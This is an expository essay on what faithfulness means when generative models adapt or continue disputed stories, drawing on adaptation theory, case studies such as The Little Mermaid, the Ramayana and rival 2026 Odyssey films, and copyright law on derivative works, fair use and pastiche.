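# Whose fidelity? How generative models should adapt and continue stories that audiences dispute

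## What does it mean for an adaptation to be faithful?

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or video on request. People sometimes ask them to adapt or continue existing stories, such as by writing a bedtime version of a fairy tale, a screenplay of a favourite novel, or a better last season for a television series. Anyone who retells a story has to decide what to keep, and audiences, authors and copyright owners have long argued over those decisions. When a model does the retelling, the company that trained it and any business that built a product on it also influence what is kept. The usual term in these arguments is faithfulness, or fidelity, which means how closely a new version keeps to an older one in some stated respect. People usually don't say which respect they mean, and this causes much of the disagreement.

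The *source work* is the older story. An *adaptation* is a new version of it in the same medium or another, such as a film of a novel or an abridgement for eight-year-olds. A *continuation* adds new events after, before or between those of the source work. Disney's 1989 animated musical is an adaptation of Hans Christian Andersen's "The Little Mermaid", and Disney's 2000 video sequel about the heroine's daughter is a continuation of the film, though hardly of Andersen's story. *Fan fiction* is writing by admirers that uses the characters or setting of a source work, usually without a licence or pay. *Canon* means the works and facts that a given authority or community counts as part of the story. For example, Andersen's mermaid has no name and Disney's is called Ariel, so whether the Little Mermaid's name is Ariel depends on whose canon is meant.

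*A Theory of Adaptation* (Hutcheon and O'Flynn, 2013) excludes sequels, prequels and fan fiction from adaptation, because never wanting a story to end is different from wanting to hear the same story again in another form. The distinction matters in practice because an adaptation can be compared with its source scene by scene, while a continuation has no matching scenes. A continuation's faithfulness therefore has to lie in how the characters behave, how the world works, how the prose or pictures feel, and whether the new events contradict the old ones.

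### Two mermaids

Andersen's *The Little Mermaid*, published on 7 April 1837 in a booklet of his *Eventyr, fortalte for Børn* ("Fairy Tales, Told for Children"), is about a soul at least as much as a prince. Its merfolk live for up to three hundred years and then turn to foam, with no afterlife, while humans die sooner but have souls that live on. A mermaid can gain a share in a soul only if a man loves her more than his father and mother and marries her. The heroine goes to the sea witch because she wants both the prince and a soul. The witch cuts out her tongue in exchange for legs on which every step feels like treading on knives. The prince grows fond of her, as he would of a child, but marries a princess whom he credits with saving him from drowning.

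Andersen's "The Little Mermaid" continues past the death and sea foam that readers may remember as its ending. The mermaid's sisters trade their hair to the witch for a knife and tell her she will get her tail back if she kills the prince before sunrise. She looks at him asleep beside his bride, throws the knife into the sea and jumps in after it. Instead of dying, she rises to join the "daughters of the air", spirits who also lack souls but can earn them through three hundred years of good deeds. The last lines are addressed to the children listening. Every good child the spirits find takes a year off their term, and every tear they shed over a naughty one adds a day.

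Disney's directors, Ron Clements and John Musker, kept the rescue, the witch, the trade of voice for legs and the prince who fails to recognise his rescuer. Their Ariel has three days to win a kiss. The witch, Ursula, cheats by disguising herself and using Ariel's voice to bewitch the prince, who later kills her with the prow of a ship. Ariel's father relents and makes her permanently human, and she marries the prince. No character in the film wants an immortal soul. The closest it comes to the subject is Ursula's song "Poor Unfortunate Souls", about those she has swindled.

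A version can be close to its source in at least seven respects, and how much the film differs from the tale varies across them.

| Respect | Andersen's tale | The 1989 film |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Rescue, bargain, failed courtship, refused murder, life as a spirit | Rescue, bargain, sabotaged courtship, battle, wedding |
| Characters | A quiet girl who leaves the treasures of wrecks to her sisters, all but one statue; a witch who states her terms and keeps them | A headstrong girl who hoards human gadgets; a witch who wants the throne |
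| Theme | Longing for an immortal soul; love that gives up its claim | A daughter's wish for a life of her own; a father who learns to let go |
| Tone | Grave, with dry jokes about rank and oysters | Comic and romantic, with a frightening villain |
| Setting | A sea kingdom below a world of church bells and convents | A sea kingdom below a sunny storybook coast |
| Form | A short prose tale with a narrator | An animated musical of under an hour and a half |
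| Effect on the audience | Sorrow, then a nudge to behave | Suspense, then relief |

The film is tolerably faithful to the events of Andersen's tale for about two-thirds of its length, but less faithful to its theme. Other adaptations could diverge further, keeping the plot and losing the theme or the reverse. Deleting only the passages about souls from Andersen's text would preserve the rescue, the knives underfoot, the wedding and the leap, but leave a story about a girl who dies because a man married somebody else. A different adaptation could follow a migrant who gives up her language and her family for a man whose name would let her stay in his country. He marries another woman. She could save herself by ruining him, but she refuses and spends decades earning by her own work the place she had hoped to receive as a gift. This version has no sea or prince, but it is closer to what Andersen's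 tale is about than the version without souls.

*The Value of Fidelity in Adaptation* (Harold, 2018) discusses a real example, Joe Wright's 2007 film of Ian McEwan's novel *Atonement*, which preserves the main events and even much of the dialogue. The reviewer A. O. Scott thinks the film loses the novel's concern with guilt and with the power of art to make up for a wrong. In the book, Briony is a writer, and the novel itself is part of her attempt to atone. Harold suggests that a film-maker could have kept that theme by making Briony a film-maker and presenting part of the film as her work, but this would have meant departing from the story. The two kinds of faithfulness, to story and to theme, conflict here, so no film could have fully achieved both.

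Harold, a philosopher, also tries to define the terms. Two works tell the same story to the degree that they lead an audience to imagine the same fictional facts in the same order. Theme is harder to define. Harold borrows the aesthetician Monroe Beardsley's distinction between a theme, which is a general subject and neither true nor false, and a thesis, which is a claim. "How a soul is won" is a theme of Andersen's tale, and "good conduct wins one" is roughly its thesis, so a sceptical modern version could keep the subject and dispute the claim. An adaptation can also keep the tone while changing most of the surface details. Harold's example is *Clueless*, a 1995 comedy about a Californian schoolgirl that shares the irony of Jane Austen's *Emma*. Alexander Zemlinsky's *Die Seejungfrau* (1905) is a more extreme case. This orchestral piece based on Andersen's tale has a storm and recurring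 musical motifs for love and pain but no words, and Hutcheon and O'Flynn still count it as an adaptation.

### The argument over fidelity

Most scholars of adaptation would rather stop using the word "faithful". The French critic André Bazin defended the idea in the middle of the last century, against colleagues who thought that real cinema should leave novels alone. In *What Is Cinema*, he argued that a poor film cannot hurt a good book, because readers who know the book still have it and some who don't will buy it. He thought cinema stood to gain from adaptation. A camera can't copy a sentence, so a director who wants to be faithful must invent an equivalent, which expands what cinema can do. One of his examples is Jean Delannoy's film of André Gide's *La Symphonie pastorale*. The novel gets much of its flavour from Gide's use of the simple past tense, which film cannot reproduce, so Delannoy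 used snow throughout to give the action a similar moral colouring.

Bazin wanted a good adaptation to restore the essence of both the letter and the spirit of the original, though people often cite him as favoring the spirit over the letter. He admired Jean Renoir's *Madame Bovary* for its faithfulness to the spirit of Flaubert, but called it a poor example for that reason. Hutcheon and O'Flynn note that reviewers invoke "spirit" to justify radical changes, and that it is as subjective as "tone" or "style". An admirer of Disney's *The Little Mermaid* can find Andersen's spirit in Ariel's longing for another world, while an admirer of Andersen can reply that the spirit was in the part about the soul. Neither can win the argument until they specify what they mean by "spirit".

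Robert Stam, a film scholar, wanted to stop using fidelity as the standard for adaptations. Stam (2000), in *Más allá de la fidelidad*, the Spanish translation of the essay "Beyond Fidelity", quotes a line from Jean-Luc Godard's film *Le Mépris* to the effect that a script is writing and a film is images and sounds. A change of medium therefore makes the adaptation different, whatever anyone intends. Stam also denied that a novel has a single core to which a film could be faithful, since the same words support many readings. He collected the moral terms that critics used for films of books, among them "betrayal", "infidelity" and "desecration". Hutcheon (2004), in *On Literary Adaptations for Screen & Stage*, summarises his view that this outrage reflects a ranking of the arts, with literature on top because it is older, because people distrust pictures and because they revere the written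 word. The subtitle of Stam (2006), *Teoria e prática da adaptação*, names his proposed replacement for fidelity, intertextuality, which is the study of how every work draws on many others.

*Twelve Fallacies in Contemporary Adaptation Theory* (Leitch, 2003) lists as its eighth fallacy the belief that fidelity is the best criterion for analysing adaptations. Thomas Leitch calls fidelity "unattainable, undesirable, and theoretically possible only in a trivial sense". A source will always be better at being itself than an adaptation is. When Gus Van Sant remade *Psycho* in 1998, promising to follow Hitchcock shot by shot, critics treated each small departure as a betrayal. Only a re-release would have been perfectly faithful, and even that would strike an audience differently after some decades. Leitch's tenth fallacy, that an adaptation adapts exactly one text, may be more useful here. David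 Lean's film of *Great Expectations* has a happier ending than the novel, and Leitch finds it arguably more Dickensian than the ending Dickens wrote. The film departed from the book in a way that suited the author's general manner. Similarly, *The Little Mermaid* (1989) is closely related to Broadway musicals and Disney's own earlier princess films, and audiences who came for those got what they wanted.

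Hutcheon and O'Flynn offer the most sympathetic alternative. They argue that an adaptation gives pleasure through "repetition with variation", which combines the comfort of the familiar with the surprise of change. Its maker may want to pay tribute to the source, question it, or erase it from memory, so a critic who assumes that every adapter was trying to copy the source will misread most adaptations.

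These arguments weaken the idea of fidelity as one overall score, but they do much less to answer the complaint that Disney took out the soul. The word "repetition" already implies that something has to carry over, and Livingston (2010), in *On the Appreciation of Cinematic Adaptations*, includes this in a definition of adaptation as a work that faithfully imitates many characteristic features of its source while diverging in others. Appreciating a work as an adaptation therefore requires comparing it with its source. As Harold reports the argument, Livingston rejects "global" fidelity as firmly as Leitch does, and doesn't think fidelity is always a virtue either. Roman Polanski's *Tess* departs from Thomas Hardy's novel in its treatment of an unread letter, and Livingston thinks the film improves on the novel there, so the comparison is useful even where the film is unfaithful.

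Harold goes further, arguing that keeping a theme is usually a merit because rebuilding one in a new medium takes skill, whereas keeping the story usually only requires cutting it to length. This argument depends on a premise about human achievement, so it is unclear whether it still holds when a machine does the rebuilding. But a reader who wants Andersen's theme may want it regardless of who deserves the credit.

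Audiences never stopped judging adaptations by their fidelity. Hutcheon expects readers of cult fantasy to be as demanding as readers of Dickens. She also admits that, having seen what an orc looks like in the film of *The Lord of the Rings*, she can never recover the orc she first imagined. This counts against Bazin, because it shows that an adaptation can alter the original for someone who knew it well. Complaints like these are coherent once they say how the adaptation is unfaithful. It is hard to argue for or against "The film betrayed Andersen", but anyone can check "The film removed the heroine's reason for wanting to marry" against the text, provided the parties agree which text is the original, even if nobody can put a number on the loss.

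### How a model produces an adaptation

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot to tell their daughter the story of the Little Mermaid. Several parties have already made choices about faithfulness before the chatbot replies, and most of them did not have this story in mind.

The earliest influence on an adaptation is what the model retains from training. A company trains a language model by having it predict the next word across a very large amount of text and adjusting billions of numbers until the predictions improve. The model retains patterns from that text, including some widely copied passages more or less word for word, but not complete books it can consult. Its patterns for "The Little Mermaid" very likely come from translations of Andersen and from many summaries, reviews and song lyrics about the Disney film. A request that doesn't specify a version can produce either one, or a blend in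 which the mermaid feels Andersen's knives underfoot and then has Disney's wedding. The model retains less of an obscure novel, so it will tend to be unfaithful by filling the gaps with plausible inventions. The company determined much of this when it chose the training text.

The parent could instead paste in Andersen's tale, which generally helps the model with events and wording. But the user then chooses the translation and where the text stops. If an excerpt stops when the mermaid leaps into the sea, it leaves out the daughters of the air, and a model working from it alone may well end the story with her turning to foam.

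A developer, meaning a person or company that builds a product on someone else's model, may give the model standing instructions that come before the user's message. Users normally don't see them. The developer of a bedtime story app might tell the model to avoid death and end happily, which would settle that the mermaid gets married before the parent has typed anything. The developer of a study aid for literature students might give the opposite instructions.

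The request is the only place where someone can say in which respects the adaptation should be faithful, such as by asking the model to keep the ending but make it funny, or to keep the plot but leave out the tongue. Hardly anyone specifies all seven. If the request is only to "make it faithful", the model still has to choose between events and theme wherever the two conflict.

After the first round of training, companies train a model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its attempts. This gives the model defaults, which are what it does when its instructions leave something open. If the raters liked gentle endings, the model may write one without being asked. It writes a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends partly on chance and partly on what came before, so two runs of the same request can differ. Small slips also grow. Once the model has called the heroine "Ariel"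 for a paragraph, the rest of the story is more likely to follow the film.

Image and video products often have a language model rewrite the user's request before the image model receives it. The rewriter might add red hair and a green tail to "the little mermaid on her last morning" to make the prompt more specific, or leave them out because it is instructed to avoid Disney's design. This step can also apply company policy on style. Khattak, Cohen and Taylor recount in *Who Holds the Camera?* that when OpenAI launched an image generator in March 2025, it barred imitation of living artists but allowed broader "studio styles". Under a rule like that, a user could have Andersen's tale in the style of a famous studio, but not in that of a living illustrator whose pictures the family owns.

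The output filter comes last. It is separate from the model's own judgment and blocks a request or a finished result. It works on categories such as violence, self-harm or likeness to a protected character, and may not account for a scene's place in the story. At the climax of Andersen's story, the mermaid holds a knife over a sleeping couple, then leaps from a ship. If a filter blocks the picture and the parent asks again without those details, the result is a mermaid looking at the sunrise, with no sign that she has just refused to kill the couple.

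## What counts as the original when versions and readers disagree?

The complaint that Disney left out the mermaid's wish for a soul is easy to check, because Andersen published one story under his own name and it survives in print. For many other works, the original is harder to identify. Homer's *Odyssey* came out of generations of singing, and the *Star Wars* story once included well over a hundred novels that its owner later removed from the canon. In such cases, people arguing over canon appeal to the text, the author's later statements, the owner's rulings, or what the audience has long taken for granted.

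### Text, author, owner, audience

The text is the natural place to start. In the *Odyssey*, the ancient Greek epic about Odysseus's ten-year voyage home from the Trojan War, the witch Circe lives in a palace. In Christopher Nolan's film of the poem, which opened in July 2026, she lives in something closer to a shed. Nicole Budrovich, who works on antiquities at the Getty museum, told Migdol and Suaya (2026), in *What Scholars of Antiquity and Ancient Myth Really Thought of The Odyssey*, that this made her a little sad. The change is plainly a departure from the text, and readers can see that without guessing at Homer's intentions. But readers can disagree about where even a famous text ends. Goldberg (2026), in *The Odyssey Files #2*, points out that readers have been uneasy about the poem's ending since at least Aristarchus, a scholar at Alexandria in the second century BC. Ancient commentators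 credit Aristarchus with placing the true end in Book 23, before Odysseus is reunited with his father. Someone who asks a model to film "the whole *Odyssey*" is taking a side in that dispute, probably without knowing it.

A text also leaves things out, and readers may then turn to the author. In October 2007, three months after the last Harry Potter novel came out, a reader at Carnegie Hall asked J. K. Rowling whether Dumbledore, the headmaster of the wizards' school, had ever been in love. Rowling answered that she had always thought of him as gay, and that he had fallen for Grindelwald, a friend of his youth who became a tyrant. None of the seven books says this. But the last one describes an intense friendship between the two, so the remark explains something on the page and contradicts nothing, which gives it about as strong a claim to count as an author's later addition can have. A reader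 can still object that Rowling could have put the fact in the books if she wanted it in the story. In a 2022 film that Rowling co-wrote, Dumbledore says that he loved Grindelwald. Warner Bros. cut about six seconds of dialogue about the relationship for the Chinese release, so on this point the canon depends on which version a viewer saw.

An owner can change the status of many works at once. In April 2014 Lucasfilm, which Disney had bought two years earlier, announced that the *Star Wars* films and the television series *The Clone Wars* were the fixed part of the story. The older novels and comics would now appear under the label "Legends". One of those novels, *Vector Prime*, had killed Chewbacca in 1999, but he was alive in the 2015 film. The announcement was meant to free new film-makers from the older stories, and it did. Everyone who needed a licence had to follow it, but it couldn't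 stop people who had grown up with the novels from feeling that the events in them had happened. Lucasfilm also went on selling the books.

Audiences sometimes overrule even the author. The habit of calling a body of fiction a "canon" owes a good deal to a joke by the priest Ronald Knox, who in 1911 applied the methods of biblical scholarship to Sherlock Holmes. Holmes enthusiasts settled on four novels and fifty-six short stories. Most of them leave out two skits about Holmes and Watson, "The Field Bazaar" and "How Watson Learned the Trick", although nobody doubts that Arthur Conan Doyle wrote them. The list lasts because people who care about Holmes rely on it when they talk to one another, not because any company enforces it.

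Different purposes call for different definitions of the original. A pupil writing an essay on *Harry Potter* needs the text, a novelist with a *Star Wars* contract needs Lucasfilm's current list of canonical works, and someone writing fan fiction about Chewbacca's funeral needs the earlier list that Lucasfilm discarded. Arguments go wrong when someone treats one purpose as the only one, for example by telling a reader that her favourite novel "didn't happen" because a company relabelled it as non-canonical.

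### A story with no first version

All of this assumes a work that somebody wrote, which hardly fits the *Ramayana*, the Indian epic about prince Rama and his wife Sita, who is abducted by Ravana, the king of Lanka. The Sanskrit poem credited to Valmiki has the most prestige and is usually considered the earliest full telling. A. K. Ramanujan, a poet and scholar at the University of Chicago, argued in the essay "Three Hundred Ramayanas", published in 1991, that the others are not better or worse copies of it. He called them "tellings" because words like "version" and "variant" imply an original from which the others vary.

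Ramanujan's examples differ on matters that most readers would call essential. In Valmiki, Rama kills Ravana, a demon with ten heads. In a Jain telling by Vimalasuri, Ravana is a noble and learned man undone by one passion, and Rama's brother kills him because Rama is too committed to non-violence to do it. This Ravana only seemed to have ten heads, because he once wore a necklace of nine gems that each reflected his face. Vimalasuri offers his telling as a correction of the foolish stories that other poets had spread, so the demand for an accurate *Ramayana* is well over a thousand years old. In a Kannada folk telling, Ravana becomes pregnant and gives birth to Sita by sneezing, so he is her father.

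A tradition can lack an original and still have fixed points. Ramanujan recounts a scene, found in some later tellings, in which Rama forbids Sita to follow him into exile. She argues with him, and when that fails, she asks whether he has ever heard of a *Ramayana* in which Sita doesn't go to the forest. He gives in. Her going is one of the fixed points, so a storyteller who left her at home would need a very good reason.

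The history department at Delhi University assigned the essay to undergraduates. In February 2008 activists from the ABVP, a Hindu nationalist student organisation, ransacked the department, saying the essay insulted Hindu gods. A legal challenge reached India's Supreme Court, and the university consulted four experts, three of whom supported the essay. In October 2011 its Academic Council voted to drop the essay anyway, over the protests of many historians. The historians had much better evidence about what people across Asia have sung and read. But evidence that many tellings exist can't settle which one a believer should revere, and appealing to "the community" didn't help, because its members were on both sides of the lawsuit. A model asked only for "the *Ramayana*" also has to choose a telling.

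### Nolan, Musk and a seven-minute *Odyssey*

Nobody owns the *Odyssey*, and we have no statements about it from its author, if it had only one. That leaves the text and the audience as guides to what counts as the original, and in 2026 the audience disagreed so strongly that one side promised to make its own film.

Nolan cast Lupita Nyong'o, who is black, as Helen of Troy, the woman whose flight or abduction started the war, and also as Helen's sister Clytemnestra. Elon Musk, who owns the social network X and whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, objected long before anyone had seen the film. Salim (2026), in *Le domande e i miti sbagliati su Elena di Troia*, dates the first attack to January, when Musk wrote that Nolan had lost his integrity. In May a profile in *Time* confirmed the double role, and Musk accused Nolan of desecrating the poem to win an Oscar. Later that month he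 called Nolan "an anti-White racist", in a post that Quillette's *Homeric Heresies* (2026) reproduces. As Quillette notes, the Oscar theory was weak because a film can meet the Academy's diversity rules with jobs behind the camera.

The film opened on 17 July. Four days later, according to *Tell Us, O Muse, of Elon Musk's Racist AI Version* (Lee, 2026), Musk promised a full-length *Odyssey* before the end of the year, made with Grok Imagine, SpaceXAI's image and video generator. The technology site tbreak quotes him as saying it would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer". A popular reply was "There is a cyclops." Musk had already cited an AI-made trailer for the poem as a sign that full films were close. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk predicts Grok will start to challenge Hollywood*, that trailer had 36 shots and imitated a 1970s Hollywood blockbuster, so it was faithful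 to a style of film rather than to Homer.

Episode 1, a seven-minute film credited to Wonder Studios and the director Dev Walker, came out on 23 October (EconoTimes, *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of ‘The Odyssey’*, 2026). *Elon Musk wygenerował własną Odyseję. "Historycznie poprawna" wersja do obejrzenia za darmo* (Krajewski, 2026) reports that it had more than six million views by 26 October. Most of the reaction described in *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) was mockery of its abrupt transitions, plastic-looking characters and modern English dialogue. One viewer thought the hard cuts showed where one prompt stopped and the next began. Another asked why everybody in a historically correct film was speaking English. Some saw the episode as progress for AI video. The announcement didn't say how many episodes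 would follow. Nolan's film had taken $1.79 billion by then.

Most of these complaints are about workmanship, so they are poor evidence of whether people wanted an adaptation closer to the *Odyssey*. A viewer who dislikes plastic faces would dislike them in any adaptation. The episode also mixes ideas of the poem from several sources. Musk set the aim, Walker and the studio decided what to ask for, and Grok Imagine filled in whatever the prompts left open. An outsider can't tell from the finished video which of them a given face or tunic came from.

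### What "historically accurate" could mean

A film of the *Odyssey* could aim to depict the Bronze Age, the period when the poem was composed, or the world inside the poem, which matches neither. The poem's heroes belong to the Bronze Age, whose great palaces fell around 1200 BC. Hanson's *The Odyssey Hullabaloo* dates the poem's composition to about 750–700 BC.

| Aim | Gods and monsters | War gear | Language |
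|---|---|---|---|
| Greece around 1200 BC | People worship gods; no monsters | Bronze plate, boar's-tusk helmets, large hide shields | Mycenaean Greek |
| Greece around 700 BC | People worship gods; no monsters | Iron weapons, bronze helmets, round shields | Early Greek dialects |
| The world of the poem | Athena intervenes in person; a cyclops eats the crew | A mixture of periods | A poetic Greek that nobody spoke at home |

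The first aim, accuracy to history, would make the plot hard to keep. Jackie Murray, a classicist quoted in University at Buffalo's *Nolan’s Odyssey is not historically accurate, but neither was Homer’s* (2026), says there is no archaeological evidence that Greeks destroyed Troy in a Trojan War, and that most archaeologists think the war more fiction than fact. In TheCollector's *The Odyssey Still Matters! Dr. Paul Cartledge on Homer’s Epic*, the historian Paul Cartledge describes Bronze Age kingdoms that were far more powerful than the poets living among their ruins seem to have understood. Musk promised accuracy to both history and Homer, but a film-maker would have to choose between them in scenes like the one with the cyclops.

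Accuracy is a more sensible thing to ask of the costumes. In *The Odyssey (2026) Has a Historical Accuracy Problem (But Not That One)*, published by the Classical Association of New England, Ilan Davidowitz defends the casting but criticises the armour. He judges the designs by their "authenticity", meaning whether the designers drew on real objects from the period, even where they changed them. His best example is the boar's-tusk helmet, because archaeologists have found such helmets and Odysseus wears one in the *Iliad*. He thinks the white outfits worn by Nolan's Trojans look like foam and plastic, and he finds the costumes of *Troy* (2004) also inaccurate but much more authentic. But the Getty curator Claire Lyons told Migdol and Suaya that literal fidelity in clothing and armour is beside the point. She also mentioned a carved seal from before 1400 BC that shows a warrior grabbing an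 enemy by the crest of his helmet, so the crested helmets that people mocked online have some ancient support.

The viewer who complained about the English had found a real problem, but using Greek wouldn't have solved it. Bronze Age Greeks didn't speak like Homer, whose verse mixes dialects and old forms in a way no community ever did in conversation. Any dialogue that a modern audience can follow is a translation, and translators disagree from the first line, where Homer calls Odysseus *polytropos* and each English version describes a slightly different hero. Emily Wilson's translation has "complicated". Lyons prefers Daniel Mendelsohn's "having round-about ways", because it covers both the winding route and the devious mind. *Is Christopher Nolan's Odyssey faithful to Homer?* (D'Angour, 2026) uses the more literal "man of many turns". The choice of translation had become part of the quarrel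 by May, when people on X were debating whether Wilson's supposedly "woke" version had ruined Nolan's chances of making a good film (DarwinCatholic, *Homer and the Decisions of a Translator*, 2026).

### Was the casting unfaithful?

Homer says very little about Helen's appearance. The classicist Leah Himmelhoch argues that he never physically describes her or Achilles. "Homer gives us actions, words, and reactions—not faces", she writes, quoted in Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Himmelhoch Examines Homer's Enduring Mystery in Wake of The Odyssey Film* (2026). People who hold that Homer's Helen was white usually point to the adjective "white-armed". The archaeologist Michael Shanks (2026), in *Christopher Nolan’s Odyssey*, calls it a stock expression for beauty, and Homer also uses it for the goddess Hera and the princess Nausicaa. So it is weak evidence about Helen in particular, though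 better evidence of what the singers and their listeners admired. They very probably pictured a pale Greek noblewoman. Even Helen's part in the war is open to argument. In the poet Stesichorus's version, she never reached Troy, and Smoot, in *Did the Helen of the Homeric Odyssey ever go to Troy?*, thinks the *Odyssey* was deliberately left compatible with that version.

Some critics of the casting argued more carefully than Musk. Angelos Chaniotis, a Greek historian of antiquity, thought Nolan wanted to provoke discussion and had added nothing to the plot or meaning. He compared the choice to black valkyries or a blond Buddha, according to Lenta.ru's *В Греции раскритиковали Нолана за темнокожую актрису в роли Елены* (2026), quoting him via the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. Vana Nikolaidou-Kyrianidou, a political philosopher in Athens, worries more broadly that adaptations built around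 modern identities lay present-day ideas over the ancient ones and strip out the context that gave the text its meaning, as Tsiliopoulos reports in *A Greek scholar's point on Nolan's interpretation of the Odyssey*. Hanson, an American classicist and conservative columnist, believes Helen is white in the poem but thinks the change does the film no harm because she is a minor figure. A black Penelope would have bothered him more, and he wishes Nolan had hired at least one Greek actor, given what the poem means in Greece. Quillette's essay sides with Nolan overall but grants that Hollywood wouldn't now cast a white actor as the Chinese heroine Mulan or as Rama.

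Nyong'o answered, in Greek Reporter's *Lupita Nyong’o Defends The Odyssey’s Helen of Troy Casting* (2026), that the source is a myth. Murray adds that earlier films of the poem cast people who looked like Norsemen, and that Nolan's cast would fit in the ancient Mediterranean. Rosa Andújar, a scholar of Greek tragedy quoted in Ms. Magazine's *Christopher Nolan’s ‘The Odyssey’ Reclaims the Diversity of the Ancient World* (2026), finds ancient precedent in the gods' holidays among the Ethiopians. The mythologist John Bucher told Migdol and Suaya that the whole dispute was a mistake, since every bard sang the song differently and "there was no canon to work out of". Quillette credits the writer Matt Yglesias with the best defence, that casting non-white actors in the founding stories of the West treats them as the inheritance of everyone who lives there.

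Some of these defences would justify too much. If "it's a myth" justified every change, it would justify an Odysseus who never goes home, and the *Ramayana* suggests that even very loose traditions have some fixed events, such as Sita going to the forest. The mention of the Ethiopians shows that Homer's audience had heard of a distant people whom the gods honoured, but not that a queen of Sparta was one of them. Murray's and Yglesias's points hold up better because neither depends on what Homer's listeners pictured. The critics have a similar problem. Chaniotis's comparison assumes that Helen's colouring matters to the story as much as the Buddha's features matter to Buddhists, and the poem gives little sign of that.

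Several classicists who welcomed the casting, or did not mind it, still found the film unfaithful. In *Allison Glazebrook discusses the portrayal of women in Christopher Nolan’s The Odyssey*, Glazebrook (2026) calls the choice of Nyong'o bold and exciting but complains that Nolan confines each woman to one role, without the sexual and intellectual complexity the women have in Homer. Leanna Boychenko, in an article from Loyola University Chicago, contrasts the film's abused Helen with the Helen of the poem, who imitated the voices of the Greeks' wives to lure the men out of the wooden horse. Goldberg thought the early fuss about fidelity was silly, asking "which text?" and "what period?", but he regretted the loss of the Odysseus who sacks a city on the way home and taunts the cyclops he has blinded. He thinks Nolan made the hero easier to understand but less interesting by softening conduct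 that modern audiences would find alien.

If the text is the standard, this is the stronger complaint, because readers can compare the scenes. Homer has Helen play a cruel and clever trick at the wooden horse, imitating the voices of the Greeks' wives, but he leaves her face to the listener's imagination. A model told to restore "Homer's Helen" should therefore start with that trick. An adaptation that matched her skin to the adjective but kept her passive would restore very little.

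### Chinese classics without an owner

Chinese makers of AI video also draw on books long out of copyright. In 2024 the video platform Kuaishou released a short fantasy series, made with its own Kling video model, based on the *Classic of Mountains and Seas*. The ancient book describes strange places and creatures, such as a nine-tailed fox that cries like a baby and eats people. It has hardly any plot to be faithful to, but viewers who know it can still check details such as the number of tails on the fox.

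*Journey to the West*, the sixteenth-century novel about a monk and the Monkey King, is a harder case because many Chinese viewers know it best from the 1986 television series and picture the Monkey King as the actor who played him. Unlike the novel, the series has an owner, so clips that rework its footage can raise a copyright question. They also conflict with how viewers remember the series. By late 2024 people were using AI to put the Monkey King on a motorbike and to turn *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a novel of family decline, into a martial-arts brawl. That December China's broadcasting regulator told platforms to remove such videos, complaining that they went against the spirit of the originals, and in January 2026 it began a month-long campaign against them.

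The word "spirit" is as vague when the regulator in Beijing uses it as it was for Bazin's readers. *Journey to the West* is a comic and irreverent expansion of older tales about a real monk's pilgrimage to India, and its hero urinates on the Buddha's hand, so someone could defend the motorbike as true to the book's spirit. But a state agency had claimed the right to define that spirit, and the platforms had to act on its reading whether or not the audience shared it.

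## How much say should authors and rights holders have?

China's regulator could impose its reading of *Journey to the West* because the platforms had to obey it. Authors and owners of newer stories also try to control what other people do with them, but their power varies. Copyright law lets an owner forbid certain uses. A contract may have given that power to a studio years ago, whatever the creator now thinks. Some objections have no legal force, such as a novelist's request that nobody else write about her characters. And a studio can have the legal right to rewrite an ending and still treat the director badly. People often ignore these distinctions when they say that a model "isn't allowed" to continue a story, or that a company "had every right" to change one.

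### What an owner can forbid

In the United States, a copyright owner controls both the copying of a work and the making of *derivative works*, which are new works based on it. The statute's examples include translations, film versions and abridgements, and courts treat sequels the same way when they use protected characters. Almost any adaptation or continuation of a novel still in copyright therefore needs the owner's permission, unless an exception applies. Copyright does not cover ideas, so anyone may write about a mermaid who gives up her voice for love. Andersen's mermaid has been out of copyright for generations, but Disney still holds the copyright in its red-haired Ariel.

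The main American exception to copyright is *fair use*. A judge weighs the purpose of the new work, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new; the nature of the source work, since fiction gets more protection than fact; how much the new work takes; and how it affects the market for the original and for licensed adaptations. No single factor decides the outcome, so people often can't be sure whether a use is fair until a court rules.

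Courts applied this test to Alice Randall's novel *The Wind Done Gone* (2001). It retells Margaret Mitchell's *Gone with the Wind* through Cynara, Scarlett O'Hara's enslaved half-sister, and reuses Mitchell's characters and famous scenes to attack her picture of contented slaves and noble masters. SunTrust Bank, the trustee for Mitchell's heirs, sued the publisher, Houghton Mifflin, and a trial judge blocked publication. The federal appeals court in Atlanta lifted the block within weeks. It thought the book was probably fair use, because Randall had to take a good deal of Mitchell's novel to criticise it and the bank had offered little evidence that readers would buy Randall's book in place of an authorised sequel. The ruling concerned only a preliminary order, and the parties settled in 2002 without a final verdict.

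Randall was deliberately unfaithful to Mitchell's outlook, which helped her publisher in court. Admirers who write continuations have a weaker defence. In 2009 J. D. Salinger sued over a Swedish author's novel about an old man who is recognisably Holden Caulfield, the hero of *The Catcher in the Rye*. A judge in New York found too little criticism of the original in it and blocked American publication. An appeals court sent the order back because the judge had used the wrong test for granting it, but agreed that Salinger would probably win. So an affectionate sequel that keeps a hero's voice and habits can be riskier in American law than a hostile one that changes him radically.

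European Union law gives member states a list of copyright exceptions rather than a general fair use test, and one exception covers caricature, parody and pastiche. In the *Deckmyn* case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice said that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and be humorous or mocking. The court first defined pastiche on 14 April 2026, in a case about two seconds of a Kraftwerk track that the producer Moses Pelham had looped in a 1997 hip-hop song. According to the operative text in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-590/23 / Judgment* (2026), a pastiche evokes an existing work, is noticeably different from it, and uses some of its protected features to enter an "artistic or creative dialogue that is recognisable as such". The dialogue can be a tribute, an open imitation of style or a criticism, and it doesn't have to be humorous. The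 European Commission IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026) explains that the creator doesn't have to prove an intention to make a pastiche. It is enough that someone who knows the source can recognise the relation. German courts still had to decide whether the song qualified as pastiche.

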